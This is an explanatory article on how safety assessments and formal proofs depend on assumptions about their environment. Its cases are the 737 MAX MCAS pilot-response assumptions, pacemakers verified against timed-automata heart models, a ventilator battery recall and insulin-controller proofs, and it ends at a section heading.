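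Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS movement to its full limit as "major" in the normal range of flight. It justified this to the NTSB by saying that pilots would readily notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. It also said they would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. The classification no longer fits if pilots do not respond promptly and correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a runaway stabiliser can leave the aircraft so far out of trim that the result is hazardous or even catastrophic.

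The third reason is also about a somewhat different failure. With a stuck sensor, MCAS stopped, let the pilots trim and started again, rather than running continuously.

Behind the classification were four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
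- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions about pilot reaction consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The word "immediate" came from the FAA's flight test guide, AC 25-7C, in which the agency told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately.

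### Where the 4 seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States, traced the response time to FAA guidance for test pilots. A test pilot knows which failure is coming, so the guidance calls for a delay before recovery, often 1 s to recognise the problem and 3 s to react. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this delay into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 s. At 0.27° per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08° in that time, which should not have been hard to overcome.

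The panel found no studies that supported the figures. The 3 s reaction time appears in guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 s. Yet FAA studies of general aviation pilots had recorded response times of many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

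A separate certification test of how the aircraft handles when out of trim allowed for even less stabilizer movement. It used 3 s of movement at the pilots' slower trim rate, or 0.6°. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved 0.8° in the same time.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. The simulated stabiliser moved at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

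On the real aircraft, a false high reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The airspeed and altitude shown on the captain's side no longer matched those on the other side, which triggered the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts. A crew had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, while the simulator pilots had only one.

Boeing in effect used an environment model in which only the stabiliser's behaviour varied and everything else in the cockpit stayed normal, but the sensor fault changed several things at once. Allowing for a wider range of reaction times would not have fixed this model, because it would still have left out the alerts that slowed pilots down.

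The certification process made the gap easy to miss. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the review covers the changes and what they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and were not affected by MCAS, although their readings affected it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the process also cover "areas affecting a change". It also found that nobody had designed human-factors tests for MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the hazard classification stayed the same.

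### Three crews with the same kind of fault

The NTSB took its account of the flights from the preliminary accident reports. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight, and the difference reached 59° on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

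| | Assumed | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nose-down movement | pilot responds within about 4 s | ran for 10 s | ran for 9 s |
| First nose-up trim by the pilots | immediate | after the movement ended | about 12 s after it began, and only partial |
| Other alerts | none in the simulator | stick shaker, airspeed and altitude alerts | the same, plus a master caution |

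These times refer to trimming. The pilots may have started pulling on the column earlier.

The Lion Air crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS moved it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation, but the last few only partially. In one sense they reacted as Boeing had assumed, since they kept trimming against the force. The NTSB's account of the flight does not mention the cutout switches.

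The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches, and the recorded data suggest that they used them after the second MCAS movement. By then the captain had countered that movement but had not restored the trim lost in the first, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 s before impact, so the switches were probably no longer set to cutout. MCAS moved the nose down again 5 s later.

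A different Lion Air crew had faced the same 20° error on the first aircraft's previous flight. They countered several MCAS movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He then switched the electric trim back on, but the problem returned and he switched the trim off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely using manual trim.

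### The NTSB's finding and the case against the crews

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It also faulted FAA guidance for permitting such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to consider every possible alert in 737 MAX assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
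2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified transport aeroplanes.
3. Notify other countries' regulators of the problem.
4. Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with.
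7. Require such tools on transport aeroplanes.

The following month, the Joint Authorities Technical Review said it wanted the FAA to base pilot response times on scientific studies. It wanted manufacturers to validate a response time for each failure, with all its cockpit effects included. It also asked the FAA to review the 4 s assumption for a runaway stabiliser. In the covering letter, the chair went further and called for designs that rely less on pilots as the main protection.

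There is evidence that the crews' actions and training also mattered. One crew safely landed an aircraft that crashed on its next flight with the same fault. Before the second accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight, which the Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did not do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review training in handling badly out-of-trim aircraft and consider the crew error of using the switches before restoring trim.

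But that error is easy to make. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mis-trim increase, and the panel recommended checking whether the written procedure emphasised trimming electrically first strongly enough. The Boeing engineering simulator that the panel tried did not reproduce the forces on the wheel. Pilots also had little chance to learn about MCAS before the first accident, because its description was dropped from the draft crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was also not fully aware of MCAS.

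NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the agency's recommendations did not rest on an analysis of the pilots' actions, which he left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations (NTSB, 2019). *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

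Better flying might have saved either aircraft, but the safety assessment would still have been flawed because it assumed that trained airline pilots in general would respond promptly and correctly. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, differed from the assumptions and from one another. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they show that the assumption needed testing with the real fault.

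### What has changed by 2026

In November 2020, the FAA approved design and training changes that let US airlines fly the MAX again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, which contain part of that act, a manufacturer seeking to certify a large airliner must show that it has used realistic pilot response times, backed by test data, analysis or other technical validation. But this requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues certain regulations, and the text as printed in April 2026 gives no date for them.

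In August 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance with a revised version. It now asks manufacturers to document pilot response times and to verify that crews will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It also asks them to consider several failure conditions at once, and what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. These points address much of what went wrong with MCAS.

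The guidance is voluntary, though, and still allows a manufacturer to treat the pilot's action as successfully completed if the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Specialists judge whether these conditions are met, using simulator or flight tests when the situation is complex. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so this kind of assessment cannot yet use a stochastic model of the pilot.

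Nor is there an agreed table of better response times to replace the 4 s. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, found that a response time measured in one situation does not carry over well to others. They listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumed response times as a gap that still needed research. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of guidance updated in September 2025, still includes the two documents that the Joint Authorities Technical Review cited for the test pilots' delay. (The list is not fully up to date, since it also includes the 1988 guidance that the FAA has cancelled.)

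There has been more progress on alerts. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has barred the FAA from certifying a new type of transport aeroplane unless its alerting system helps the crew prioritise their actions. The ban exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. The law sets separate deadlines for safety enhancements to the MAX family. Newly built aircraft must have them within one year of the certification of the largest version, the 737-10, and aircraft already flying must have them within three years. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) certified the smallest version, the 737-7, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts that addressed the act and NTSB recommendations.

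These documents do not show which of the seven recommendations the NTSB has formally closed. Judging by their content, the fourth and fifth recommendations, on validating assumptions about pilots, remain at least partly unmet, because the 2024 guidance calls for verification but researchers were still looking for a standard method that year. The seventh also looks incomplete, because the general alerting requirement covers new aircraft types but leaves many existing ones unchanged.

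## Pacemakers verified against models of the heart

Once a doctor has programmed a pacemaker, it works without a human operator, and the uncertain part of its environment is the patient's heart. The pacemakers described here contain no machine learning, but researchers have published detailed models of both the device and the heart, so readers can see what a proof covered and left out.

In a healthy heart, an electrical signal starts in the atria (the upper chambers), pauses at a relay called the atrioventricular node, and then makes the ventricles (the lower chambers) pump. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire, or lead, in the right atrium and another in the right ventricle. Each lead senses when the tissue around it activates and can also deliver a pulse that activates it. If an expected beat does not arrive in time, the pacemaker supplies a pulse.

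Each pacemaker pulse affects what the heart does next, and therefore what the pacemaker senses next. Testing the device with a recorded heartbeat misses this effect because a recording does not respond to pulses. For this reason, Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam argued in *Model-based Closed-loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers* (2011) that tests generated without regard to the patient's heart are not effective. The safety requirements also concern the patient, since they limit how slowly or quickly the heart may beat. A verifier therefore needs models of both the heart and the pacemaker.

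### Heart and pacemaker as timed automata

In 2012 Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, wrote both models as timed automata. A timed automaton consists of:

- a finite set of locations, such as "waiting for a beat", one of which is the starting point;
- clocks, which all run at the same speed and can be reset to zero;
- edges from one location to another, each with an event, a guard (a condition on the clocks that must hold before the automaton can take the edge) and a list of clocks to reset;
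- invariants, which limit how long the automaton may stay in a location.

The state of the automaton is its current location and the values of its clocks. Guards and invariants let the modeller specify a range of times for an event instead of an exact time. If an edge has the guard t ≥ 5 and the location before it has the invariant t ≤ 10, the event can happen at any value of t from 5 to 10. Several automata can run in parallel and interact through shared events, so when the heart automaton produces a ventricular beat, the pacemaker automaton receives it. UPPAAL, a model-checking program, then explores every state the combined system can reach.

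The pacemaker model follows published descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific. It uses these typical clinical settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | longest gap allowed between ventricular beats | 1,000 ms |
| Atrioventricular interval | longest wait for a ventricular beat after an atrial one | 150 ms |
| Upper rate interval | shortest gap between a ventricular beat and a ventricular pulse | 400 ms |
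| Atrial blanking period | atrial signals ignored after a ventricular beat | 50 ms |
| Atrial refractory period | atrial signals noted but not answered with a pulse | 100 ms |
| Ventricular refractory period | ventricular signals ignored after a ventricular beat | 150 ms |

The heart model is much simpler. The atrium and the ventricle can each beat again at any time between a minimum and a maximum wait after its own last beat. With a minimum of zero and no maximum, this "random heart" can produce every sequence of signals the pacemaker could sense.

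Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between ventricular beats never exceeds 1,000 ms (60 beats per minute) and that the pacemaker never delivers a ventricular pulse less than 400 ms after the previous ventricular beat (150 beats per minute). They checked only the settings in the table. Two years later, in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues repeated the check for all 8,000 combinations of settings.

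The lower limit is a weaker guarantee than it sounds because the property counts every pacing pulse as a beat, even if the pulse reaches the ventricle and the muscle fails to contract.

### Endless-loop tachycardia

A pacemaker can also make a heart beat too fast without breaking either limit. Endless-loop tachycardia (tachycardia is an abnormally fast heart rate) develops as follows:

1. The ventricles produce an extra, early beat.
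2. The signal travels backwards through the heart and activates the atria.
3. The pacemaker senses an atrial beat. It cannot tell that the signal came from below, so it starts its 150 ms wait for a ventricular beat.
4. No ventricular beat arrives, and the pacemaker delivers a pulse to the ventricles. The signal from this pulse also travels backwards, and the sequence continues from step 2.

In the models, the backward journey takes 150 to 200 ms, so the signal reaches the atria after the 100 ms refractory period ends. The 150 ms wait would then end 300 to 350 ms after the last pulse, but the upper rate interval delays the next pulse until 400 ms. The heart therefore beats at a fixed rate of 150 beats per minute until something interrupts the loop.

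Tests of either part alone would not find this, because the heart would normally recover from one extra beat on its own and the pacemaker responds to each atrial signal exactly as specified. Jiang and colleagues therefore used UPPAAL to check whether the combined model had an endless run with this pattern. To represent a healthy heart, they had set the minimum wait between the heart's own beats above 400 ms. UPPAAL found no such run, because nothing in the constrained model could carry a signal from the ventricles back to the atria. They then manually added a component that conducts in both directions, and the loop appeared. They knew what to add because endless-loop tachycardia was already a well-known clinical problem.

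Manufacturers have a remedy for the endless run. When the pattern has repeated several times at the upper rate limit, the pacemaker lengthens its atrial refractory period to 500 ms for one cycle, so it does not respond to the next backward signal. With this feature in the model, the endless run disappeared and both rate limits still held. But the proof covers a simplified version of the feature. Boston Scientific's algorithm compares each backward delay with earlier ones in the same patient, whereas the model compares each delay with a fixed range of 150 to 200 ms because UPPAAL could not store past clock values.

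### How much detail a heart model needs

The healthy-heart model was too specific and missed a condition that some patients have. The unrestricted random heart does include runs that look like endless-loop tachycardia, but they are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues obtained one in their 2014 work. It showed a ventricular pulse, an atrial beat, another pulse and another atrial beat, repeated forever. A cardiologist could explain this in two ways: the pulses might be travelling backwards, or the atria might be beating fast on their own at just those moments. Both happen in real patients, but only backward conduction makes the pacemaker responsible for the fast rate. (Models of blood glucose, used to verify insulin pumps, involve a similar choice between detail and coverage.)

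To deal with this, they built a series of heart models, each of which allows all the behaviour of the more detailed one before it. The most detailed model represents the heart as a very large number of small pieces of tissue, each with its own timing. It is unusable for verification, partly because nobody can measure how all the pieces connect in a patient. A simpler model has three points joined by two paths, with the atrioventricular node in the middle. Another has two points and one path, and the simplest is the random heart, in which the two points are independent.

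The models are related by timed simulation, so the simpler model can match every event and delay of the more detailed one. Each model therefore over-approximates the more detailed ones, and a safety proof for it also holds for them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two rate limits hold for the real heart. This conclusion also requires the tissue model to allow everything a real heart can do, an assumption about physiology that UPPAAL cannot check.

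This series of models let the researchers start with a permissive model and add detail only when they needed it to check a counterexample. For the endless loop, they moved to the model with one path and required the heart's own atrial beats to be at least 400 ms apart. Backward conduction was then the only remaining explanation for the violation, so the violation was real.

In another case, the first counterexample was spurious. In some patients the atria beat very fast, but the atrioventricular node blocks many of the signals, which keeps the ventricles at a safe rate. The verification tested whether a pacemaker could defeat this protection by delivering a ventricular pulse after each atrial beat. In the first counterexample, which came from the model with one path, the heart itself passed every atrial beat to the ventricles. A real node would have blocked some of them because it needs time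 to recover. In the three-point model, which includes that recovery time, UPPAAL found a different run in which the pacemaker did drive the ventricles too fast.

Pacemakers have a feature for this condition too, which stops following the atria when it detects a fast atrial rhythm. Adding it to the model exposed two further faults:

- When the pacemaker switches back to normal operation, it can deliver the next ventricular pulse up to 150 ms late. This breaks the lower rate limit that the team had already proved for the simpler pacemaker.
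- The switch may never happen. The feature counts atrial gaps shorter than 350 ms as fast. If the atria beat every 190 ms and one beat falls in the blanking period, the pacemaker measures a single gap of 380 ms and counts it as slow.

Jiang and colleagues judged both runs possible in a real heart. They could not say whether a commercial pacemaker has the same faults, because they built their pacemaker model from published descriptions, without access to the manufacturer's software.

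### Chen and Jiang's procedure

All of this refinement was manual and required knowledge of both cardiology and formal methods. Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out a general procedure that a specialist in medicine or traffic could use without knowing formal methods. It adapts the loop that Microsoft used for device drivers, but refines the model of the environment rather than the model of the program. Their worked example is a pedestrian and an automated car at traffic lights, so they have not shown that the procedure works for a heart.

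The expert starts with two easily understood models, a law-abiding pedestrian who crosses only on green and a jaywalker who may cross on red. Both take 1 to 4 s to cross. The procedure then makes these models more permissive using three rules that require no knowledge of traffic. It can widen a time range, remove a pedestrian's need to wait for a signal, and merge two models of the same structure by taking the lower minimum and the higher maximum of their time ranges.

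In the example, Chen and Jiang widen the law-abiding pedestrian's crossing time to between 0 and 10 s and the jaywalker's to between 1 and 15 s. They then remove the law-abiding pedestrian's link to the traffic light and merge the two models into one pedestrian who may cross at any time and take up to 15 s. The models form a tree, with the merged pedestrian at the root and the expert's two models as the leaves.

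The car has a deliberately bad controller, which drives across whenever its own light is green. UPPAAL starts at the root and finds a collision, but at this level the cause is unclear. Moving down the tree separates two causes:

1. On one branch, the collision still occurs with the expert's original jaywalker. The pedestrian crosses on red in front of a car that has a green light.
2. On the other branch, it occurs when a pedestrian starts on green and takes up to 10 s, but not when the crossing takes 1 to 4 s. The expert "subtracts" the faster pedestrian from the slower one, which leaves a law-abiding pedestrian who needs longer than the original model allowed. The collision occurs again, because the lights change while this person is still in the road.

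Here the procedure found a danger that neither of the expert's models contained, but it could not establish by itself that the danger was real. The widened model allows crossing times of both 10 s and 0 s, and a person has to judge that some pedestrians do take 10 s to cross but nobody crosses in 0 s.

Chen and Jiang write that a system that passes at the root is safe under all possible environment conditions. This claim is too strong even for their example, since someone who falls may be in the road for longer than 15 s. A wider range of times would cover that case, but their rules would still never produce a second pedestrian or a broken traffic light, because the initial models may differ only in their parameters and the light was kept fixed because it varies so little.

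So refinement only chooses among behaviours that the model can already express. But a permissive model can cover causes it does not represent, provided that they affect the system only through signals already in the model. In the pacemaker work, the unrestricted random heart included the endless loop without any backward path, because it let the atria beat at any time. The missing path caused problems when the team restricted the model to healthy hearts and when they tried to interpret a run. By contrast, no choice of beat timings can represent a failing battery, because that changes the pacemaker itself.

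Automatic methods for finding assumptions have a similar limit. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues infer the conditions under which a system meets its requirements, but they express these as conditions on the system's existing inputs.

### A battery recall and the assumptions nobody wrote down

In 2017 Fu, Guo and colleagues, in *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, studied medical devices recalled in the United States and traced failures to conditions that the designers had never stated. One of the devices was a HeartWare pump that helps a weak heart move blood. A static discharge could corrupt the data in its motor controller and stop the pump. The researchers interpreted this as an unstated assumption that the air around the device would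 be humid enough to prevent static from building up.

Their main example is a ventilator made by Dräger, whose battery could run out much earlier than its charge indicator showed. According to Fu and colleagues, the designers had implicitly assumed normal room temperature. A cold battery holds less charge, so the controller would overestimate the remaining time and might not sound the low-power alarm before the ventilator stopped.

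They write such an assumption as A(s, E′, D). Here s is a property of the device, E′ is the set of outside conditions that affect it, and D lists the value of s under each condition, with a number for how strongly that condition counts. For a battery with a nominal capacity of 1 Ah, the entries are:

| Condition | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 15 to 35 °C | 1 Ah |
| −10 °C to just under 15 °C | 1 − 2(25 − T)/100 Ah |
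| 10 to 30% relative humidity | 0.9 Ah |
| 40 to 60% relative humidity | 1 Ah |

At −10 °C the formula gives 0.3 Ah. A ventilator drawing 1 A would then stop after 18 minutes, when a controller that assumed 1 Ah would still expect 42 minutes of power. The alarm in the model sounds when 30 to 35 minutes remain, so it would not have sounded. (At this current, the alarm would fail only below about −4 °C, which is very cold for a hospital room.)

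When two assumptions concern the same property, an algorithm takes the value from the condition that has more weight, or the worse value if the weights are equal. This may be too optimistic when effects add up, because a battery that is both cold and dry could be worse than one that is only cold. The entries also leave gaps, such as humidity between 30% and 40%.

Fu and colleagues converted the ventilator and its assumptions into timed automata and used UPPAAL to check whether the alarm always comes before shutdown. This was true only when the model included the assumptions, because the controller then receives the value of the battery's reduced capacity. A real ventilator would need a temperature sensor, or some other way to measure what the battery can still deliver.

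The records of the recall point to a different cause. Dräger's *Important Safety Notice* (2014) blamed sulfation, a chemical deterioration of the battery that frequent short use made worse. The following June, Dräger's *Consigne importante de sécurité* (2015), a letter to French customers, attributed the sulfation to a faulty charging algorithm and said the replacement batteries had a production problem at the supplier. The US Food and Drug Administration's record of the recall that Fu and colleagues cite, *Class 1 Device Recall PS500 of an IACS Workstation Critical Care* (2015), gives the cause as a nonconforming material or component. In November, Dräger's second *Consigne importante de sécurité* (2015) added that the charging software could not prevent premature ageing in every pattern of use. The company had seen the problem only in units that hospitals regularly used while moving patients.

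None of these documents names room temperature as the cause. Fu and colleagues say that the alarm for a complete loss of power did not sound, but according to all three Dräger letters, it did sound once the battery was empty, although the earlier low-battery warnings sometimes failed.

Their notation could have described the real problem, which was that capacity depended on the battery's age and the number of short trips. But somebody would first have had to suspect that short trips mattered, which Dräger learned from devices already in use. Even then, finding a remedy took time. MassDevice's *FDA expands Draeger ventilator recall, includes power supply batteries* reported that new power-supply firmware had also failed to correct the fault.

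*Modeling and Integrating Human Interaction Assumptions* later extended the same group's notation to people. *UACFinder* (2020) describes a tool the group built to search for unstated assumptions. Developers take most assumptions for granted and find them too tedious to document, so the tool looks for parts of a design model that tend to contain them. The method therefore depends less on someone's imagination, but it can't find an assumption that isn't reflected in the design model.

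### Cardiac devices and heart models in 2025 and 2026

Some newer work requires more detailed heart models than timed automata can provide. An implantable defibrillator, which stops dangerously fast rhythms, analyses recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) explains that timed automata cannot produce these recordings. It uses a grid of small hybrid systems as a compromise, since full equations for the whole heart are too complex to verify. *SimICD* (2025) connects a virtual heart to a realistic defibrillator algorithm and simulates an episode from detection through treatment, which tests the algorithm but does not prove it correct.

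*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) provides a solver and a checker for models of a treatment that uses electric fields to destroy the heart tissue causing an abnormal rhythm. In general, a certificate lets a separate program confirm that a calculation is correct, but not that the tissue model behind it is accurate.

The tools for timed automata have also improved. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes a version of UPPAAL that can use the same model for exhaustive checking or for estimating probabilities. An engineer with data on how often each beat timing occurs could use it to estimate how often a bad heart rhythm would occur. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review, covers a proposal by Moreira and Campos to have language models explain counterexamples in ordinary language to experts untrained in verification. This could help a cardiologist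 understand a counterexample from the random heart, though the cardiologist would still have to decide whether a patient's heart could behave that way.

Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, make the much stronger claim that testing software for artificial organs finds only the failures someone thought of, and that formal verification "closes that gap". Verification does close it for unexpected combinations of events that the specification allows, as the delayed pulse after a mode switch illustrates. But they acknowledge that the proof covers only executions the specification allows. A proof of the ventilator's software would have missed the ageing battery if the specification had assumed that the battery kept its capacity.

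## Insulin delivery proved safe within bounds on the patient

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, supplies insulin using a sensor, an algorithm and a pump. As with a pacemaker, the uncertain part of the environment is the patient's body. But glucose changes continuously, so the models are differential equations whose parameters vary from patient to patient.

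In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove that a controller keeps glucose in a safe range for every patient and meal within stated bounds. The controller is a short set of formulas with no machine learning.

### The sensor, the algorithm and the pump

A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes. These levels lag behind those in the blood. An algorithm on the pump or a phone uses the readings to set the rate at which the pump infuses insulin under the skin. Hybrid systems adjust the background dose automatically but rely on the user to announce meals. The designs in this section try to work without these announcements, which users sometimes omit.

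The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Glucose above this range damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves over time, while glucose far below it (severe hypoglycaemia) can lead to coma or death. The pump cannot remove insulin, so after an overdose it can only stop delivery while the insulin wears off. With the population averages that Singh and colleagues use, the extra insulin in the blood halves about every 7.5 minutes, and its effect on glucose fades with a half-life of about 28 minutes. A controller that detects a meal only from rising glucose must therefore give enough insulin to stop the rise without leaving insulin still active after the meal is over.

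### The Bergman minimal model

The proof uses the Bergman minimal model, which describes the patient with three equations (a prime means the rate of change per minute):

G′ = −S_G·G − X·(G + G_b) + D

X′ = −P₂·X + P₃·I

I′ = −n·(I + I_b) + u/V

| Symbol | Meaning | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| G | blood glucose, relative to the patient's basal (resting) level G_b | |
| X | insulin action, or how strongly insulin is removing glucose | |
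| I | insulin in the blood, relative to its basal level I_b | |
| D | rate at which a meal adds glucose | |
| u | pump rate | |
| S_G | how quickly glucose returns to basal without extra insulin | 0.028 per min |
| P₂ | how quickly insulin action fades | 0.025 per min |
| P₃ | insulin sensitivity, or how strongly insulin in the blood builds up insulin action | 0.000013 per min² per mU/L |
| n | how quickly the body clears insulin from the blood | 0.093 per min |
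| V | volume through which the insulin spreads | 12 L |

In the first equation, the body pulls glucose back towards its basal level, insulin removes glucose in proportion to how much glucose there is, and meals add glucose. The pump appears only in the third equation. It changes the insulin in the blood, which changes insulin action, which changes glucose.

### A controller in three stages

For a patient with a basal level of 80 mg/dL, the safe range of 70 to 180 runs from G_lo = −10 to G_hi = 100 relative to basal. Singh and colleagues call this range a tube. Their controller works backwards along the chain from glucose to the pump:

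1. From the glucose level it sets a target for insulin action, X_ref = κ₁·Ψ(e_G). The number e_G is −1 at the bottom of the range, 0 in the middle and 1 at the top. The function Ψ is 0 for anything up to 0 and rises smoothly to 1. The target is therefore zero below 125 mg/dL and reaches its maximum, κ₁, at 180.
2. From the gap between this target and the estimated insulin action, it sets a target for insulin in the blood, I_ref, between 0 and κ₂.
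3. From the gap between that target and the estimated insulin in the blood, it sets the pump rate between 0 and the pump's maximum, u_max, which is 144 mU (thousandths of a unit) per minute in the simulations.

Each gap must stay within a "funnel", a permitted error that narrows from p_X to q_X for insulin action (X) and from p_I to q_I for insulin in the blood (I). No sensor measures X or I, so an extended Kalman filter estimates them by combining the glucose readings with the model's predictions. The bounds on its errors are Δ_X and Δ_I.

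Singh and colleagues describe the controller as model-free because its formulas contain no patient parameters apart from basal glucose. But the filter uses the Bergman model with population averages, and the proof assumes that the real patient's S_G, P₂, P₃ and n each lie between known limits. It also assumes that D, the rate at which food raises glucose, never exceeds a maximum, D_max. Within that limit, the patient may eat at any time and as often as they like, so the model of eating is nondeterministic.

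The designer must then choose settings that satisfy six conditions. The endings "lo" and "hi" mark the lowest and highest values in a range. r_X and r_I are the fastest corrections the controller might need, allowing for a moving target, a narrowing funnel and a changing estimation error.

| What must be possible | Condition |
|---|---|
| At the top of the range, insulin removes glucose faster than the largest meal adds it | (κ₁ − p_X − Δ_X)(G_hi + G_b) > D_max |
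| At the bottom, the body raises glucose faster than leftover insulin lowers it | −S_G,lo·G_lo > (p_X + Δ_X)(G_lo + G_b) |
| Insulin action can rise fast enough | P₃,lo(κ₂ − p_I − Δ_I) − P₂,hi(κ₁ − q_X + Δ_X) > r_X |
| Insulin action can fade fast enough | P₂,lo(q_X − Δ_X) − P₃,hi(p_I + Δ_I) > r_X |
| The pump can raise insulin in the blood fast enough | u_max/V − n_hi(κ₂ − q_I + Δ_I + I_b) > r_I |
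| The body can clear insulin from the blood fast enough | n_lo(q_I − Δ_I + I_b) > r_I |

The theorem is that if these conditions hold, the assumed bounds are correct, and glucose and both gaps start inside their limits, then glucose stays in the safe range forever and the pump never needs to exceed its maximum rate or run backwards. The proof is by contradiction. If glucose reached 180 for the first time, the first condition would make it fall at that moment, so it could not cross 180. The second condition similarly prevents glucose from dropping below 70, and the other four keep the two gaps inside their funnels.

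### A sensitive patient and a large meal

Most of the values in the second condition are published. At 70 mg/dL, the average body raises its own glucose by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. Leftover insulin action removes 70 times (p_X + Δ_X), so p_X + Δ_X must be less than 0.004 per minute. If a patient's basal level is 72 mg/dL, their body raises glucose by only 0.056 mg/dL per minute at 70, which reduces the limit to 0.0008.

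Higher insulin sensitivity can break this condition. Suppose 5 mU/L of extra insulin remains in the blood (an invented figure). In the average patient, insulin action settles at P₃·I/P₂ = 0.0026, which removes 0.18 mg/dL per minute when glucose is at 70 mg/dL, and glucose rises. In a patient three times as sensitive, insulin action settles at 0.0078 and removes 0.55 mg/dL per minute, so glucose keeps falling below 70 even though the pump delivered the same amount of insulin. The fourth condition is meant to prevent this, but it can only do so if the assumed range for P₃ includes such a patient.

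A large meal can exceed what the theorem covers at the top of the range. Suppose the designer chooses settings that make κ₁ − p_X − Δ_X equal to 0.02 (also invented). The first condition then covers meals that add up to 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 mg/dL per minute. If a meal adds 3, a meal 50% larger, absorbed at the same speed, adds 4.5, and the theorem no longer applies. Glucose at 180 would still fall, because the condition leaves out the body's tendency to return to basal, which removes another 2.8 mg/dL per minute. The meal would have to add more than 6.4 to push glucose out of the range.

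The conditions also conflict with one another. The left side of the fourth condition limits how much the target for insulin action may change each minute. For the average patient, this limit is below 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001, because q_X is smaller than p_X. With κ₁ above 0.02 and Ψ close to a straight line, the target changes by at least 0.00036 for every 1 mg/dL between 125 and 180, so glucose may rise by no more than about 0.27 mg/dL per minute. But at 125 mg/dL, a meal at the 3.6 limit raises glucose by about 2.3 mg/dL per minute before extra insulin takes effect, more than eight times the allowed rate. A different shape for Ψ would help only if glucose stayed away from the levels where the curve is steep.

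This suggests that the conditions may be very hard to meet for ordinary meals. Singh and colleagues give no values for κ₁, p_X or D_max, so readers cannot check whether the simulated controller met these conditions.

### Simulated patients, with three equations and with thirteen

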